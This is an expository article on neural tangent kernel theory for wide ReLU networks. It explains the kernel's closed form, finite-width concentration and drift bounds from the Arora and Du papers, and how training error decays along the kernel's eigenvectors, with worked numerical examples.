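# Neural tangent kernel predictions as training sets grow: convergence of the kernel matrix and the learned function in wide ReLU networks

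## The network, its kernel, and which quantity grows

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how training changes the output of a very wide neural network. A kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number that measures their similarity. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input by combining the known labels according to these similarities, and fitting one to data means solving a system of linear equations. Neural networks are much harder to analyse because their output depends nonlinearly on their weights. But as the width of a network (the number of neurons in each hidden layer) goes to infinity, training it by gradient descent comes to act like a kernel method that uses the NTK. The NTK depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, so we can compute it before training starts.

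Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). They fixed a finite dataset and sent the widths of the hidden layers to infinity one after another. At finite width the kernel varies with the random draw of the weights. They proved that in the limit it converges to a deterministic kernel and stays there through any finite stretch of training. Their proof assumes a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero. They used ReLU in their experiments, however, and did not think the smoothness condition essential.

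Two 2019 papers on ReLU networks replaced the infinite-width limit with conditions on a finite width. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du et al., 2019) studied a network with one hidden layer, predicted its training error step by step, and bounded its test error. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du et al., 2019) studied networks of any depth with all layers trained, and proved that after training, a wide enough network makes nearly the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK.

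Both papers fix the training data and then let the width grow, so their convergence theorems do not cover the limit where the number of training examples n goes to infinity. Instead, n is a parameter that appears mainly in the width the proofs require, which grows as a polynomial in n, and also in the bound on test error.

### The network and its training

The two-layer network of *Fine-Grained Analysis* computes

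f(x) = m^(−1/2) Σ_r a_r max(w_rᵀx, 0), with r running from 1 to m.

The input x is a vector of d numbers and has length 1. Each of the m hidden neurons has a weight vector w_r, also of d numbers, and an output weight a_r. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active on x when w_rᵀx ≥ 0 and inactive otherwise, so each neuron is active on half of the sphere of possible inputs.

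At initialization, each coordinate of every w_r is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation κ ≤ 1, and each a_r is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Training changes only the first-layer weights w_r. Keeping the output weights a_r fixed simplifies the algebra. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) also argues that this should make little difference when the input dimension d is large, because the first layer has md weights and the second has only m.

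The training set consists of n inputs x_1, …, x_n with labels y_1, …, y_n between −1 and 1. Write u_i for the network's current prediction f(x_i). Training tries to reduce the squared loss, ½ Σ_i (u_i − y_i)². Gradient descent does this by repeated small steps. At each step it computes the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way by an amount proportional to a learning rate η. For this network the step is

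w_r(k+1) = w_r(k) − η m^(−1/2) a_r Σ_i (u_i(k) − y_i) 1{w_r(k)ᵀx_i ≥ 0} x_i,

where k counts steps and 1{·} equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it fails. Each example pulls on the neurons that are active on it, in proportion to its current error, and leaves the others alone.

The loss is not convex in the weights, so no textbook theorem guarantees that these steps reach zero loss. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by tracking the n predictions instead of the weights. Both 2019 papers build on this approach.

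### From weights to predictions

Let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that training becomes a continuous motion in time t. Collect all trained weights in one long vector θ, and let g_i be the gradient of f(x_i) with respect to θ, that is, the list of how much the prediction at x_i would change per unit change of each weight. Gradient descent on the squared loss then reads

dθ/dt = −Σ_j (u_j − y_j) g_j.

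By the chain rule the prediction at x_i changes at the rate g_i · dθ/dt, which gives

du_i/dt = −Σ_j (g_i · g_j)(u_j − y_j).

Put the inner products g_i · g_j into an n by n matrix H(t), and the n equations become one:

du/dt = −H(t)(u − y).

These equations don't depend on width, or even on the model being a neural network. The entry H_ij measures how strongly an error on example j changes the prediction on example i. With finite step sizes, the same matrix, written H(k), determines how the predictions change from one step to the next, up to a small correction for neurons that switch on or off during the step.

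The equation's predictions depend on the eigenvalues of H. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Because H is a symmetric n by n matrix, it has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and the error vector u − y splits into n components along them. If H stayed constant, the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ would shrink like e^(−λt), regardless of the other components. All eigenvalues of H are zero or positive, because its entries are inner products. If an eigenvalue were zero, training would never remove the corresponding component of the error.

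### One random neuron and two inputs

For the two-layer network the entries of H are easy to compute. The gradient of f(x_i) with respect to w_r is m^(−1/2) a_r x_i if neuron r is active on x_i, and zero if it is silent. Multiply the gradients for two inputs and add over the neurons. The signs disappear, since a_r² = 1, and what remains is

H_ij = x_iᵀx_j × (the fraction of the m neurons active on both x_i and x_j).

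At initialization the neurons are independent random draws. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of neurons active on both inputs approaches the probability that a single random neuron is active on both as m grows, with an error of order m^(−1/2).

A picture yields that probability. Take the plane through the origin that contains x_i and x_j, and let α be the angle between them. Only the part of w lying in this plane affects w·x_i and w·x_j, and for a normal distribution the direction of that part is uniform around the circle. The neuron is active on x_i when this direction lies within 90 degrees of x_i, which is a half-circle centred on x_i, and likewise for x_j. Two half-circles whose centres stand α apart overlap in an arc of π − α. The chance of landing in it is (π − α)/(2π). Writing t for the inner product x_iᵀx_j, which for unit vectors equals cos α, the limit of H_ij is

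h(t) = t(π − arccos t)/(2π).

Here t is an inner product, although in du/dt it denotes time. The formula does not depend on the initialization scale κ, because the length of w does not affect the sign of wᵀx.

The limiting kernel matrix H^∞ has entries h(x_iᵀx_j). Its diagonal entries are h(1) = 1/2, because a random neuron is active on any input with probability 1/2. Inputs at right angles give h(0) = 0 and have no effect on each other. Opposite inputs also give zero, because no neuron is active on both.

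For two training inputs 60 degrees apart, t = 1/2, a random neuron is active on both with probability 1/3, and h(t) = 1/6. So H^∞ has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/6 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3. If the network starts with outputs of zero and the two inputs have the same label, the error lies along (1, 1) and decays at rate 2/3. If they have opposite labels, the error lies along (1, −1) and decays at rate 1/3, so similar inputs with different labels take longer to fit.

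The smallest eigenvalue of H^∞, here 1/3, is called λ0. It sets the guaranteed speed of training, and Du and colleagues proved that it is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel. The later paper *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) likewise uses the smallest eigenvalue of its own infinite-width kernel matrix to control convergence.

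### Kernel regression

Kernel regression fits labels with a weighted sum of similarities. Given a kernel K, it predicts

f*(x) = Σ_j c_j K(x, x_j),

and chooses the coefficients c_j so that f* matches every training label exactly. That requirement is a system of n linear equations, with solution c = (H^∞)⁻¹y when the kernel matrix is H^∞. The predictor is therefore the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs, times the inverse kernel matrix, times the labels. A positive λ0 ensures that the inverse exists.

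Many functions fit n given labels exactly. Kernel regression gives the one with the smallest kernel norm, a measure of size that is defined by the kernel and is infinite for functions the kernel cannot represent. The squared norm of the predictor f* is yᵀ(H^∞)⁻¹y. In the example with two inputs 60 degrees apart, labels of 1 and 1 give coefficients of 3/2 each and a squared norm of 3. The prediction is about 1.08 at the midpoint between the inputs and about −0.22 at the point opposite that midpoint. Labels of 1 and −1 give coefficients of 3 and −3, a squared norm of 6, and a prediction of exactly zero at the midpoint.

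If H(t) stays fixed throughout training, then du/dt = −H(t)(u − y) is the same equation that kernel regression follows when fitted by gradient descent. A network that starts with zero output everywhere then converges to f*. Jacot and colleagues showed that a network with nonzero initial output keeps a remainder from its random initial function. The 2019 papers therefore make the initial output small. *Fine-Grained Analysis* uses a small κ, and *On Exact Computation* multiplies the network's output by a small constant.

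### The kernel with both layers trained

*On Exact Computation* trains every weight, so its kernel has an additional term. The gradient of f(x) with respect to the output weight a_r is m^(−1/2) max(w_rᵀx, 0). Multiplying these gradients for two inputs and averaging over a neuron with standard normal weights gives

[√(1 − t²) + t(π − arccos t)]/(2π) = h(t) + √(1 − t²)/(2π).

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) takes both this average and the probability (π − α)/(2π) from a formula by Cho and Saul. Adding the first-layer term h(t) to the average gives 2h(t) + √(1 − t²)/(2π), the full kernel of a two-layer network in the scaling used so far.

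The formula in *On Exact Computation* looks different because the network there has an extra factor of √2 after each hidden layer, which keeps the average squared length of the signal constant from layer to layer. The factor doubles the kernel. The first-layer term becomes 2h(t), the output-layer term becomes 2h(t) + √(1 − t²)/π, and the sum is 4h(t) + √(1 − t²)/π. Comparing eigenvalues between the two papers requires accounting for both the doubling and the additional term.

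When the output layer is trained too, inputs at right angles, which do not interact under h, have a kernel value of 1/π (about 0.32), compared with 2 for an input paired with itself. The kernel also now depends on the initial scale of the weights. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the variance of the initial weights multiplies the output-layer average but not the first-layer probability, so a small initialization with frozen output scaling shrinks only the output-layer term.

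Deeper networks follow the same pattern, with one term for each layer of weights. Jacot and colleagues write the kernel as a recursion in which adding a layer multiplies the old kernel by the probability that a neuron in the new layer is active on both inputs, then adds a term for the new last layer of weights. For unit inputs the result depends only on t at every depth, and *Learning with Neural Tangent Kernels in Near Input Sparsity Time* (2021) writes the whole ReLU kernel as a function of t on the interval from −1 to 1.

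### Why the matrix can stay still

Everything above requires H(t) to stay close to its starting value, and the factor m^(−1/2) in front of the network makes that possible. It keeps each neuron's gradient at order m^(−1/2), so when m is large each neuron barely moves and few switch between active and silent. The m small movements still add up to a change in output large enough to fit the labels. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov, 2022) contrasts this with the usual parameterization, which has no such factor and instead starts the output weights small. With that parameterization, the initial kernel grows in proportion to the width, and one cannot expect it to stop changing during training.

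Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel for networks of depth four on inputs around a circle, with ten random initializations at each of two widths. At width 500, the kernel varied visibly between initializations and grew during 200 steps of training. At width 10,000, it varied less and hardly changed during training. The average over initializations was almost the same at both widths.

This is called "lazy" training, or training in the kernel regime. In feature learning, by contrast, the kernel matrix changes substantially and adapts to the data. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, cautions that a theorem about lazy training may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, consider this division too sharp. In their experiments,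 the change in each hidden neuron's activation vanishes as width grows, but the combined change across the last hidden layer does not. This is compatible with a constant kernel, which does not require the combined change to vanish.

### Three different limits

Two quantities can grow, the width m and the training set size n, and results about "the NTK limit" differ in which one does.

| What grows | What stays fixed | Question |
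|---|---|---|
| Width m | The n training examples | Do the kernel matrix and the trained predictions of a finite network approach those of the fixed kernel? |
| Training set size n | The kernel, with width already infinite | How do the eigenvalues of H^∞ change, and does kernel regression approach the function behind the labels? |
| Both m and n | A relation between them, often involving d too | How much width keeps the infinite-width description accurate, and what happens below that? |

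With n fixed, the kernel matrix has a fixed size, and it converges if each of its n² entries does. This is the setting of Jacot and colleagues and of the 2019 convergence theorems. As n grows, the matrix gains rows and columns, so it has no single limit, but the learned function can converge, and so can the eigenvalues after division by n. St-Arnaud and colleagues study the growing-n setting, using infinitely wide networks whose depth increases with the size of the dataset.

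The order of the limits matters because no finite width is enough for every n. The matrix H(k) of the two-layer network consists of inner products between n vectors with md entries each. At any fixed width, adding examples eventually makes n exceed md. The vectors are then linearly dependent, so H(k) has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, whereas H^∞ has none as long as no two inputs are parallel. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* shows that in the linearized version of the network, with m, n and d all large, md needs to exceed n by only a logarithmic factor for the finite-width matrix to concentrate around the infinite-width one. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) calculates test error when width, training set size and input dimension grow in fixed proportion, a regime in which finite width continues to affect the error.

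## How a finite network's kernel matrix approaches its limit

A finite two-layer network trains like its infinitely wide counterpart if its initial kernel matrix H(0) is close to H^∞ and H(k) stays close to H(0) at every later step k. With too few neurons, H(0) is a poor estimate of H^∞, and large weight movements can take H(k) far from H(0). In *Fine-Grained Analysis*, Arora and colleagues bounded both errors for a fixed training set, mostly with lemmas from the earlier paper by Du and colleagues. Both bounds shrink like 1/√m as the width m grows, but the bound on the change during training grows much faster with the number of training examples n.

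### The matrix at initialization

Each entry H_ij(0) is an average of m independent terms, one per neuron, each equal to x_iᵀx_j or zero. Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent terms that all lie in a bounded interval, here one of length at most 1. It bounds the probability that the average misses its expected value by more than s, and here the bound is 2exp(−2ms²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ′ and solving for s gives

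|H_ij(0) − H^∞_ij| ≤ √(log(2/δ′)/(2m)).

All n² entries use the same m neurons, so their errors are not independent. A union bound still applies, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. If each entry has a failure probability of δ/n², then with probability at least 1 − δ every entry lies within √(log(2n²/δ)/(2m)) of its limit. This bound depends on the training set size only through the logarithm, so for a fixed m and δ = 0.01, going from 100 examples to 10,000 raises it by 28%.

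To measure the error of the whole matrix, Arora and colleagues used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With n² entries, it is at most n times the largest entry error:

‖H(0) − H^∞‖_F = O(n√(log(n/δ)/m)),

where O(·) hides constant factors. This is their Lemma C.3.

The experiments used n = 10,000 training images and m = 10,000 neurons. For δ = 0.01, the logarithm of 2n²/δ is about 23.7, so with probability at least 0.99, all 10⁸ entries of H(0) lie within about 0.034 of their limits. This error is small compared with the diagonal entries of H^∞, which are 1/2, but the resulting bound on the Frobenius norm of H(0) − H^∞ is 10,000 times larger, about 340.

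The Hoeffding bound holds for all 10⁸ entries at once, so it overstates the typical error. Each diagonal entry has a standard deviation of 0.005, and no other entry has a larger one. The root-mean-square Frobenius error is therefore at most n/(2√m) = 50.

### Why accurate entries are not enough

Training speed depends on the eigenvalues of the matrix, and many small errors in the entries can add up to a large error in an eigenvalue. Suppose every entry of H(0) were too large by 0.034. The error matrix would multiply the vector (1, 1, …, 1) by 10,000 × 0.034 = 340, the largest value the Frobenius bound allows. Random errors are very unlikely to be this uniform, but a bound on individual entries does not rule it out.

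The size that matters for comparison is the smallest eigenvalue λ0. Suppose for a moment that no neuron switches between active and inactive during a step. The error vector after that step is (I − ηH(k))(u(k) − y), where I is the identity matrix. With H^∞ in place of H(k), the step would shrink the error by a factor of at most 1 − ηλ0. The difference between the matrices can add back η‖H(k) − H^∞‖ times the current error, so

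‖u(k+1) − y‖ ≤ (1 − η(λ0 − ‖H(k) − H^∞‖)) ‖u(k) − y‖.

Once the difference exceeds λ0, this inequality no longer guarantees any progress. Each of the n diagonal entries of H^∞ is 1/2, so its eigenvalues average 1/2 and λ0, the smallest, is at most 1/2. A Frobenius error of 340, or even 50, is therefore far too large. To bring the bound for 10,000 examples down to 1/4, half the largest possible λ0, the network would need about 19 billion neurons. In practice λ0 is smaller still and falls as examples are added, so the required width is even greater.

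The same problem can arise with only two examples. For two inputs one degree apart, the off-diagonal entry of H^∞ is 0.4971 and λ0 is about 0.0029. Each neuron has a 1/180 probability of being active on exactly one of the inputs, so in a network with 100 neurons there is a 57% chance that none is. If so, and half the neurons are active on both inputs, the diagonal of H(0) is exactly right and the off-diagonal entry is 0.4999, an error of less than 0.003. But the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is then about 0.00008, so the network would take about 37 times as long to fit opposite labels on these inputs as it would under H^∞.

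A limit theorem for fixed n can obscure how the error depends on n. Jacot and colleagues measure the distance between kernels by the leading eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the dataset, and they note that on a finite dataset, convergence in this distance is equivalent to convergence at each pair of points. That is correct for limits, but at a given width the two measures of error can differ by a factor as large as n.

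*On Exact Computation* shows that a finite network's kernel can classify images much less accurately than the exact infinite-width kernel. Arora and colleagues took randomly initialized convolutional networks with 128 channels per layer (the convolutional counterpart of width) and used the inner products of their gradients as a kernel. They compared this kernel with the exact one at telling airplanes from cars in the CIFAR-10 image collection. For an 11-layer network, the exact kernel reached 93.05% accuracy and the finite-width kernel 87.80%, the median of ten random draws. When the network also averaged each channel over the whole image before its output, the exact kernel reached 95.40% and the finite-width kernel only 56.55%, where guessing gives 50%. These networks are narrow and convolutional, so the accuracies do not apply to the two-layer case.

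### Only switching neurons change the matrix

During training the weights move, so H(k) could drift away from H(0). In the two-layer network, each entry is x_iᵀx_j times the fraction of neurons active on both inputs. The inputs never change, so however far the weights move, an entry can change only if some neuron switches between active and inactive on x_i or x_j. A switch by one neuron on x_i changes only row i and column i of the matrix, by at most 1/m per entry.

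The kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off because the activation is ReLU and the output weights are fixed. With a smooth activation, the derivative varies continuously, so every movement of the weights changes the kernel a little. Jacot and colleagues assumed a bounded second derivative to control that change. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at the kink, so no such bound exists and the proof has to count switches. Training the output layer would also add products of neuron outputs to the kernel, and these change with the length of the weight vectors even when no neuron switches.

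### How far the neurons move

The first step in counting switches is to bound how far each neuron moves. In one gradient step, neuron r moves by at most (η/√m) Σ_i |u_i(k) − y_i|, which is at most (η√n/√m)‖u(k) − y‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees that the error ‖u(k) − y‖ shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ηλ0/4 at each step, so the movements form a geometric series. Its sum is finite even over infinitely many steps, and the learning rate cancels:

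‖w_r(k) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ 4√n ‖y − u(0)‖/(√m λ0).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the initial error is of order √(n/δ), so no neuron ever moves farther than a distance R of order n/(√m λ0 √δ) (Lemma C.1).

Du and colleagues used induction over the training steps to avoid a circular argument, since the loss keeps falling only if the matrix stays close to its starting value, and the bound on the matrix relies on the falling loss. If the loss has fallen at the guaranteed rate so far, the neurons are still within R of where they started, so few of them can have switched. The smallest eigenvalue of the current matrix is therefore still at least λ0/2, and the loss falls at the guaranteed rate in the next step too. The induction requires a width that grows as the sixth power of n.

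### How few neurons switch

Moving a neuron's weight vector by at most R changes w_rᵀx_i by at most R, because x_i has length 1. The neuron can therefore switch between active and inactive on x_i only if |w_r(0)ᵀx_i| ≤ R. The starting value w_r(0)ᵀx_i has a normal distribution with standard deviation κ, so its density is at most 1/(√(2π)κ). The probability that |w_r(0)ᵀx_i| ≤ R is thus at most 2R/(√(2π)κ), or about 0.8R/κ.

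Entry ij can change by no more than the fraction of neurons at risk on x_i plus the fraction at risk on x_j. On average this is at most about 1.6R/κ. Arora and colleagues added this up over all n² entries and applied Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. The result is Lemma C.2:

‖H(k) − H(0)‖_F = O(n³/(√m λ0 κ δ^(3/2))) for all steps k.

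One count of the neurons at risk covers every step, because the initial weights alone determine which neurons are at risk.

Two of the three factors of n come from summing over the n² entries, and the third comes from R. Summing the absolute values of the changes gives a loose bound on their Frobenius norm. If the changes are spread evenly over the matrix, the sum is n times the norm. The resulting bound is roughly n² times the error at initialization, so it is the largest term in the bound on the total distance between H(k) and H^∞.

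The lemma also bounds the change in the gradients. Let Z(k) be the matrix whose columns are the gradients at the n inputs. Then ‖Z(k) − Z(0)‖_F² equals the number of neuron–input pairs that have switched, divided by m. The bound on this squared norm shrinks like 1/√m, so the bound on the norm shrinks only like m^(−1/4).

A small initialization scale κ keeps the network's initial output close to zero, which the comparison with kernel regression requires. But it also starts every neuron close to the border between active and inactive, where a small change in its weights is enough to switch it. If κ falls by a factor of ten, the network must be a hundred times as wide to keep R/κ constant.

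For two inputs 60 degrees apart, where λ0 = 1/3, the bounds are informative at large widths. With κ = 0.1, both labels equal to 1, and 100 million neurons, R is about 0.0024. At most about 1.9% of the neurons are at risk on each input, and each entry changes by at most 0.038 on average.

The lemmas give no useful bounds when n = m = 10,000. The experiments in *Fine-Grained Analysis* used labels of 1 and −1 and κ = 0.01, so the initial error is about 100 and Lemma C.1 gives R = 400/λ0. Since λ0 is at most 1/2, R is at least 800. A typical starting value of w_rᵀx_i is only about 0.01, so the bound allows every neuron to switch on every input. The resulting bound on the change in the matrix exceeds 10¹⁵, but no entry can change by more than 1, so the Frobenius norm of the change is at most 10,000. Networks of this size still learned true labels faster than random ones in the experiments, as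 H^∞ predicts, although they were far narrower than the width the lemmas show to be sufficient.

### Deeper networks

With more than one hidden layer and all weights trained, each entry of the kernel matrix is a sum with one term per layer of weights, and no longer an average of independent terms. Each term is the product of two inner products, one between the two inputs' activations entering that layer and one between their gradients backpropagated to that layer's output.

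In *On Exact Computation*, Arora and colleagues proved that this still converges to the NTK at initialization. Let the network have L hidden layers, and take any two inputs of length at most 1. Their Theorem 3.1 states that if every hidden layer has a width of at least order

L⁶ε⁻⁴ log(L/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the inner product of the two gradients lies within (L+1)ε of the NTK. The NTK of a unit input with itself is exactly L + 1 in this scaling, so ε is the relative error on the diagonal. For three hidden layers and a relative error of 10%, L⁶ε⁻⁴ is about 7.3 million, before the logarithm and an unspecified constant.

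The forward signals are easier to analyze because, given the signals in one layer, the neurons in the next are independent. Daniely, Frostig and Singer showed in 2016 that a width of order L²ε⁻² log(L/δ) keeps the signals' inner products within ε of their limits at every layer.

The backward signals are harder to analyze because they pass through the same weights that determined which neurons are active. The proof conditions on the forward signals of both inputs, which fixes a layer's weights in only two directions and leaves them random and normally distributed in all others. Replacing the weights with a fresh random copy therefore changes the backward inner product by only about one over the square root of the width. After this replacement, each layer multiplies the backward inner product by twice the fraction of its neurons active on both inputs.

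The factor ε⁻⁴ comes from the fraction of neurons that are active on both inputs. The probability that a neuron is active on both depends on the angle between the signals, and when the signals are nearly parallel, a small error in their correlation produces a much larger error in the angle. Signals one degree apart have a correlation only 0.00015 below that of identical signals, but the probability differs by 0.0028. In general, accuracy ε in the probability requires accuracy of order ε² in the correlation, which raises the required width from order ε⁻² to order ε⁻⁴. With one hidden layer and a fixed output layer, the angle between the inputs is known exactly, so by Hoeffding's inequality a width of order ε⁻² is enough.

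The factor L⁶ has a similar explanation. A width of order L²ε⁻⁴ controls the backward signals only to within 3Lε, because each layer adds error. Replacing ε by ε/(3L) brings this error down to ε and raises the width to order L⁶ε⁻⁴.

The theorem covers a single pair of inputs at initialization. A union bound extends it to all pairs in a training set and increases the required width by a factor logarithmic in n. Keeping the whole matrix's error small relative to λ0 requires much more width, because ε must shrink in proportion to λ0/n. The width needed for initialization alone then grows like n⁴/λ0⁴.

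Earlier results did not say how wide a network must be for its kernel to be close to the limit. Jacot and colleagues take the layer widths to infinity one at a time. This simplifies the proof because each layer receives signals whose inner products have already reached their limits, so no errors build up. But each layer is already infinitely wide when the next begins to grow, so the result does not describe any finite network. Jacot and colleagues expected their results to hold also when only the narrowest layer has to grow. In 2019, Greg Yang let all layers grow at the same rate. Theorem 3.1 requires only that the narrowest layer be wide enough, whatever the relative widths of the layers.

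### When depth grows as well

The width that Theorem 3.1 requires grows with L, so at any fixed width the guarantee stops applying once the network is deep enough. St-Arnaud and colleagues summarize two earlier analyses, by Hanin and Nica (2020) and by Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), which found that when depth is large compared with width, the variance of the kernel at initialization is much larger than its mean. Two random draws of the same architecture can then have very different kernels. Theorem 3.1 does not cover the large range of widths between that regime and order L⁶.

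St-Arnaud and colleagues let the width grow much faster than the depth. The kernel then has a deterministic limit, but at great depth it carries little information about the inputs, because each layer makes the signals of different inputs more alike. For two orthogonal inputs, the correlation between their signals is 0 at the start, 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it tends to 1 as depth grows. The ratio of the NTK between two distinct inputs to its diagonal value tends to 1/4, unless the inputs are opposite each other. The kernel matrix remains invertible, so kernel regression can still fit the training labels. But a new input has nearly the same kernel value with every training example, so it gets nearly the same prediction wherever it lies. They prove that the prediction stays informative if the depth and the training time scale suitably with the size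 of the dataset.

They measured neuron movement in a ReLU network with two hidden layers trained on text. When the width rose from 10,000 to 30,000, the combined change in the last hidden layer rose from 4.9 to 10.6. The largest change in any single neuron also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, so these two widths do not show the shrinking movement per neuron that the theory predicts for the limit. The ratio of the combined change to the largest single change rose from 51 to 77, so the larger network spread its movement over more neurons.

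## How the training error shrinks along the kernel's eigenvectors

Du and colleagues guarantee a training speed that depends only on the smallest eigenvalue λ0, so it is the same for all labels. But in 2017, Zhang and colleagues had observed that networks fit random labels much more slowly than true ones. Arora and colleagues explained the difference in *Fine-Grained Analysis* with a formula for the training error that uses all the eigenvalues and depends on the labels.

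### The theorem

Let λ_1, …, λ_n be the eigenvalues of H^∞, from largest to smallest, so that λ_n is λ0. Let v_1, …, v_n be the corresponding eigenvectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The number v_iᵀy is then the component of the label vector y along v_i. As before, u(k) is the vector of the network's n predictions after k steps, and η is the learning rate. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialization, for every step k = 0, 1, 2, …

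‖y − u(k)‖ = √(Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_iᵀy)²) ± ε.

Here ε is a tolerance chosen in advance, and ±ε means that the two sides differ by at most ε. The theorem has four conditions:

- λ0 is positive.
- The initialization scale κ is at most of order εδ/√n.
- The learning rate η is at most of order λ0/n².
- The width m is at least of order n⁷/(λ0⁴κ²δ⁴ε²).

At step 0 the sum under the root equals ‖y‖², because the network's outputs start near zero and its errors are essentially the labels. Each step multiplies the component of the error along v_i by 1 − ηλ_i, so that component falls to about a third in 1/(ηλ_i) steps. After k steps the network has fitted the components whose eigenvalues are well above 1/(ηk) and has barely fitted those whose eigenvalues are well below it. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) applies the same cutoff to diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise.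 If the eigenvalues fall into two groups with a gap between them, the model learns the two groups of components at separate times.

The tolerance ε is absolute. With 10,000 labels of 1 and −1, ‖y‖ is 100, so ε = 1 is 1% of the initial error. Once the square root in the formula falls below ε, the formula no longer determines how fast the remaining error shrinks, although the guarantee of Du and colleagues still applies.

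### The exact formula for a fixed kernel

The proof compares the network's predictions with an idealized sequence ũ(k), which starts at zero and always uses H^∞:

ũ(0) = 0, ũ(k+1) = ũ(k) − ηH^∞(ũ(k) − y).

Subtracting y from both sides gives ũ(k+1) − y = (I − ηH^∞)(ũ(k) − y). Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, and the initial error is −y, so

ũ(k) − y = −(I − ηH^∞)^k y.

Now write the labels as y = Σ_i (v_iᵀy) v_i. Multiplying v_i by I − ηH^∞ only scales it by 1 − ηλ_i, and doing so k times scales it by (1 − ηλ_i)^k. Hence

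ũ(k) − y = −Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^k (v_iᵀy) v_i.

The eigenvectors are orthonormal, so the squared length of this vector is Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_iᵀy)². This formula is exact for any learning rate, but a component shrinks only if ηλ_i is less than 2.

### Two inputs, fast and slow labels

For two inputs 30 degrees apart, the off-diagonal entry of H^∞ is 0.361, so the eigenvalues are 0.861 along (1, 1) and 0.139 along (1, −1). With η = 0.1, each step removes 8.6% of the error along (1, 1) but only 1.4% along (1, −1). The table gives the remaining error of the idealized sequence as a share of the initial error.

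| Labels | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 41% | 1.1% | below 0.001% |
| (1, −1) | 87% | 50% | 1.5% |
| (1, 0) | 68% | 35% | 1.1% |

The error falls to 1% of its initial value in 52 steps for equal labels and 329 steps for opposite ones. The labels (1, 0) have equal components along both eigenvectors, so their error drops quickly at first and then slowly. After 50 steps, the predictions for these labels are 0.75 and 0.24. Their average is already within about 1% of the average label, but their difference is only about half the difference between the labels.

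### Three sources of error in the real network

A real network departs from the idealized sequence because its initial output is not exactly zero, some neurons switch between active and inactive, and its kernel matrix is not exactly H^∞. Arora and colleagues bound each of these errors separately.

To handle switching, they separate the neurons at risk on each input x_i from the rest. A neuron that cannot switch on x_i responds linearly to changes in its weights, so its contribution to the change in the prediction is exactly the one in −ηH(k)(u(k) − y). The neurons at risk add an error proportional to their number. Over all inputs, this error is at most of order

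ηn^(5/2)/(√m κλ0δ^(3/2)) × ‖u(k) − y‖.

Replacing H(k) by H^∞ adds at most η‖H(k) − H^∞‖ ‖u(k) − y‖. By the bounds on matrix drift, this is larger than the switching error by a factor of √n. If ζ(k) stands for the sum of both errors at step k, the network's update becomes

u(k+1) − u(k) = −ηH^∞(u(k) − y) + ζ(k).

Applying this equation repeatedly from step 0 gives

u(k) − y = −(I − ηH^∞)^k y + (I − ηH^∞)^k u(0) + Σ_t (I − ηH^∞)^t ζ(k−1−t), with t running from 0 to k − 1.

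The term −(I − ηH^∞)^k y is the idealized error. The condition on η keeps every factor 1 − ηλ_i between 0 and 1, so the matrix powers can only shrink the other two terms.

The initial output u(0) enters through the middle term. Each initial prediction has mean zero and variance κ²/2, so with high probability ‖u(0)‖ is at most of order √n κ/δ. The condition on κ makes this bound smaller than ε.

The final sum collects the errors from switching and drift. Each ζ is proportional to the training error at that step, so later steps add less, and the matrix powers shrink what earlier steps added. The total after k steps is at most of order

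k(1 − ηλ0/4)^(k−1) × ηn^(7/2)/(√m λ0κδ²).

This bound is zero at the start, peaks after about 4/(ηλ0) steps and then falls towards zero. The learning rate cancels at the peak, leaving n^(7/2)/(√m λ0²κδ²). Requiring this to be at most ε gives the theorem's condition on the width.

### True, random and worst-case labels

Arora and colleagues tested the explanation on two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). From each they took two classes, with 10,000 training images in total. They scaled every image to length 1 and labelled one class 1 and the other −1. The network had 10,000 neurons and κ = 0.01. They trained its first layer with a learning rate of 0.001 until the loss converged, using full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step.

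They ran the training with the true labels, with random labels, and with worst-case labels equal to the eigenvector of the smallest eigenvalue. They also computed the eigenvalues of H^∞ and the components of each label vector along its eigenvectors. On both collections:

- The eigenvalues fell off quickly.
- The true labels had their largest components along the top eigenvectors, and the network fitted them faster than random labels.
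- The components of the random labels were spread almost evenly over all eigenvectors.
- Training on the worst-case labels was the slowest.

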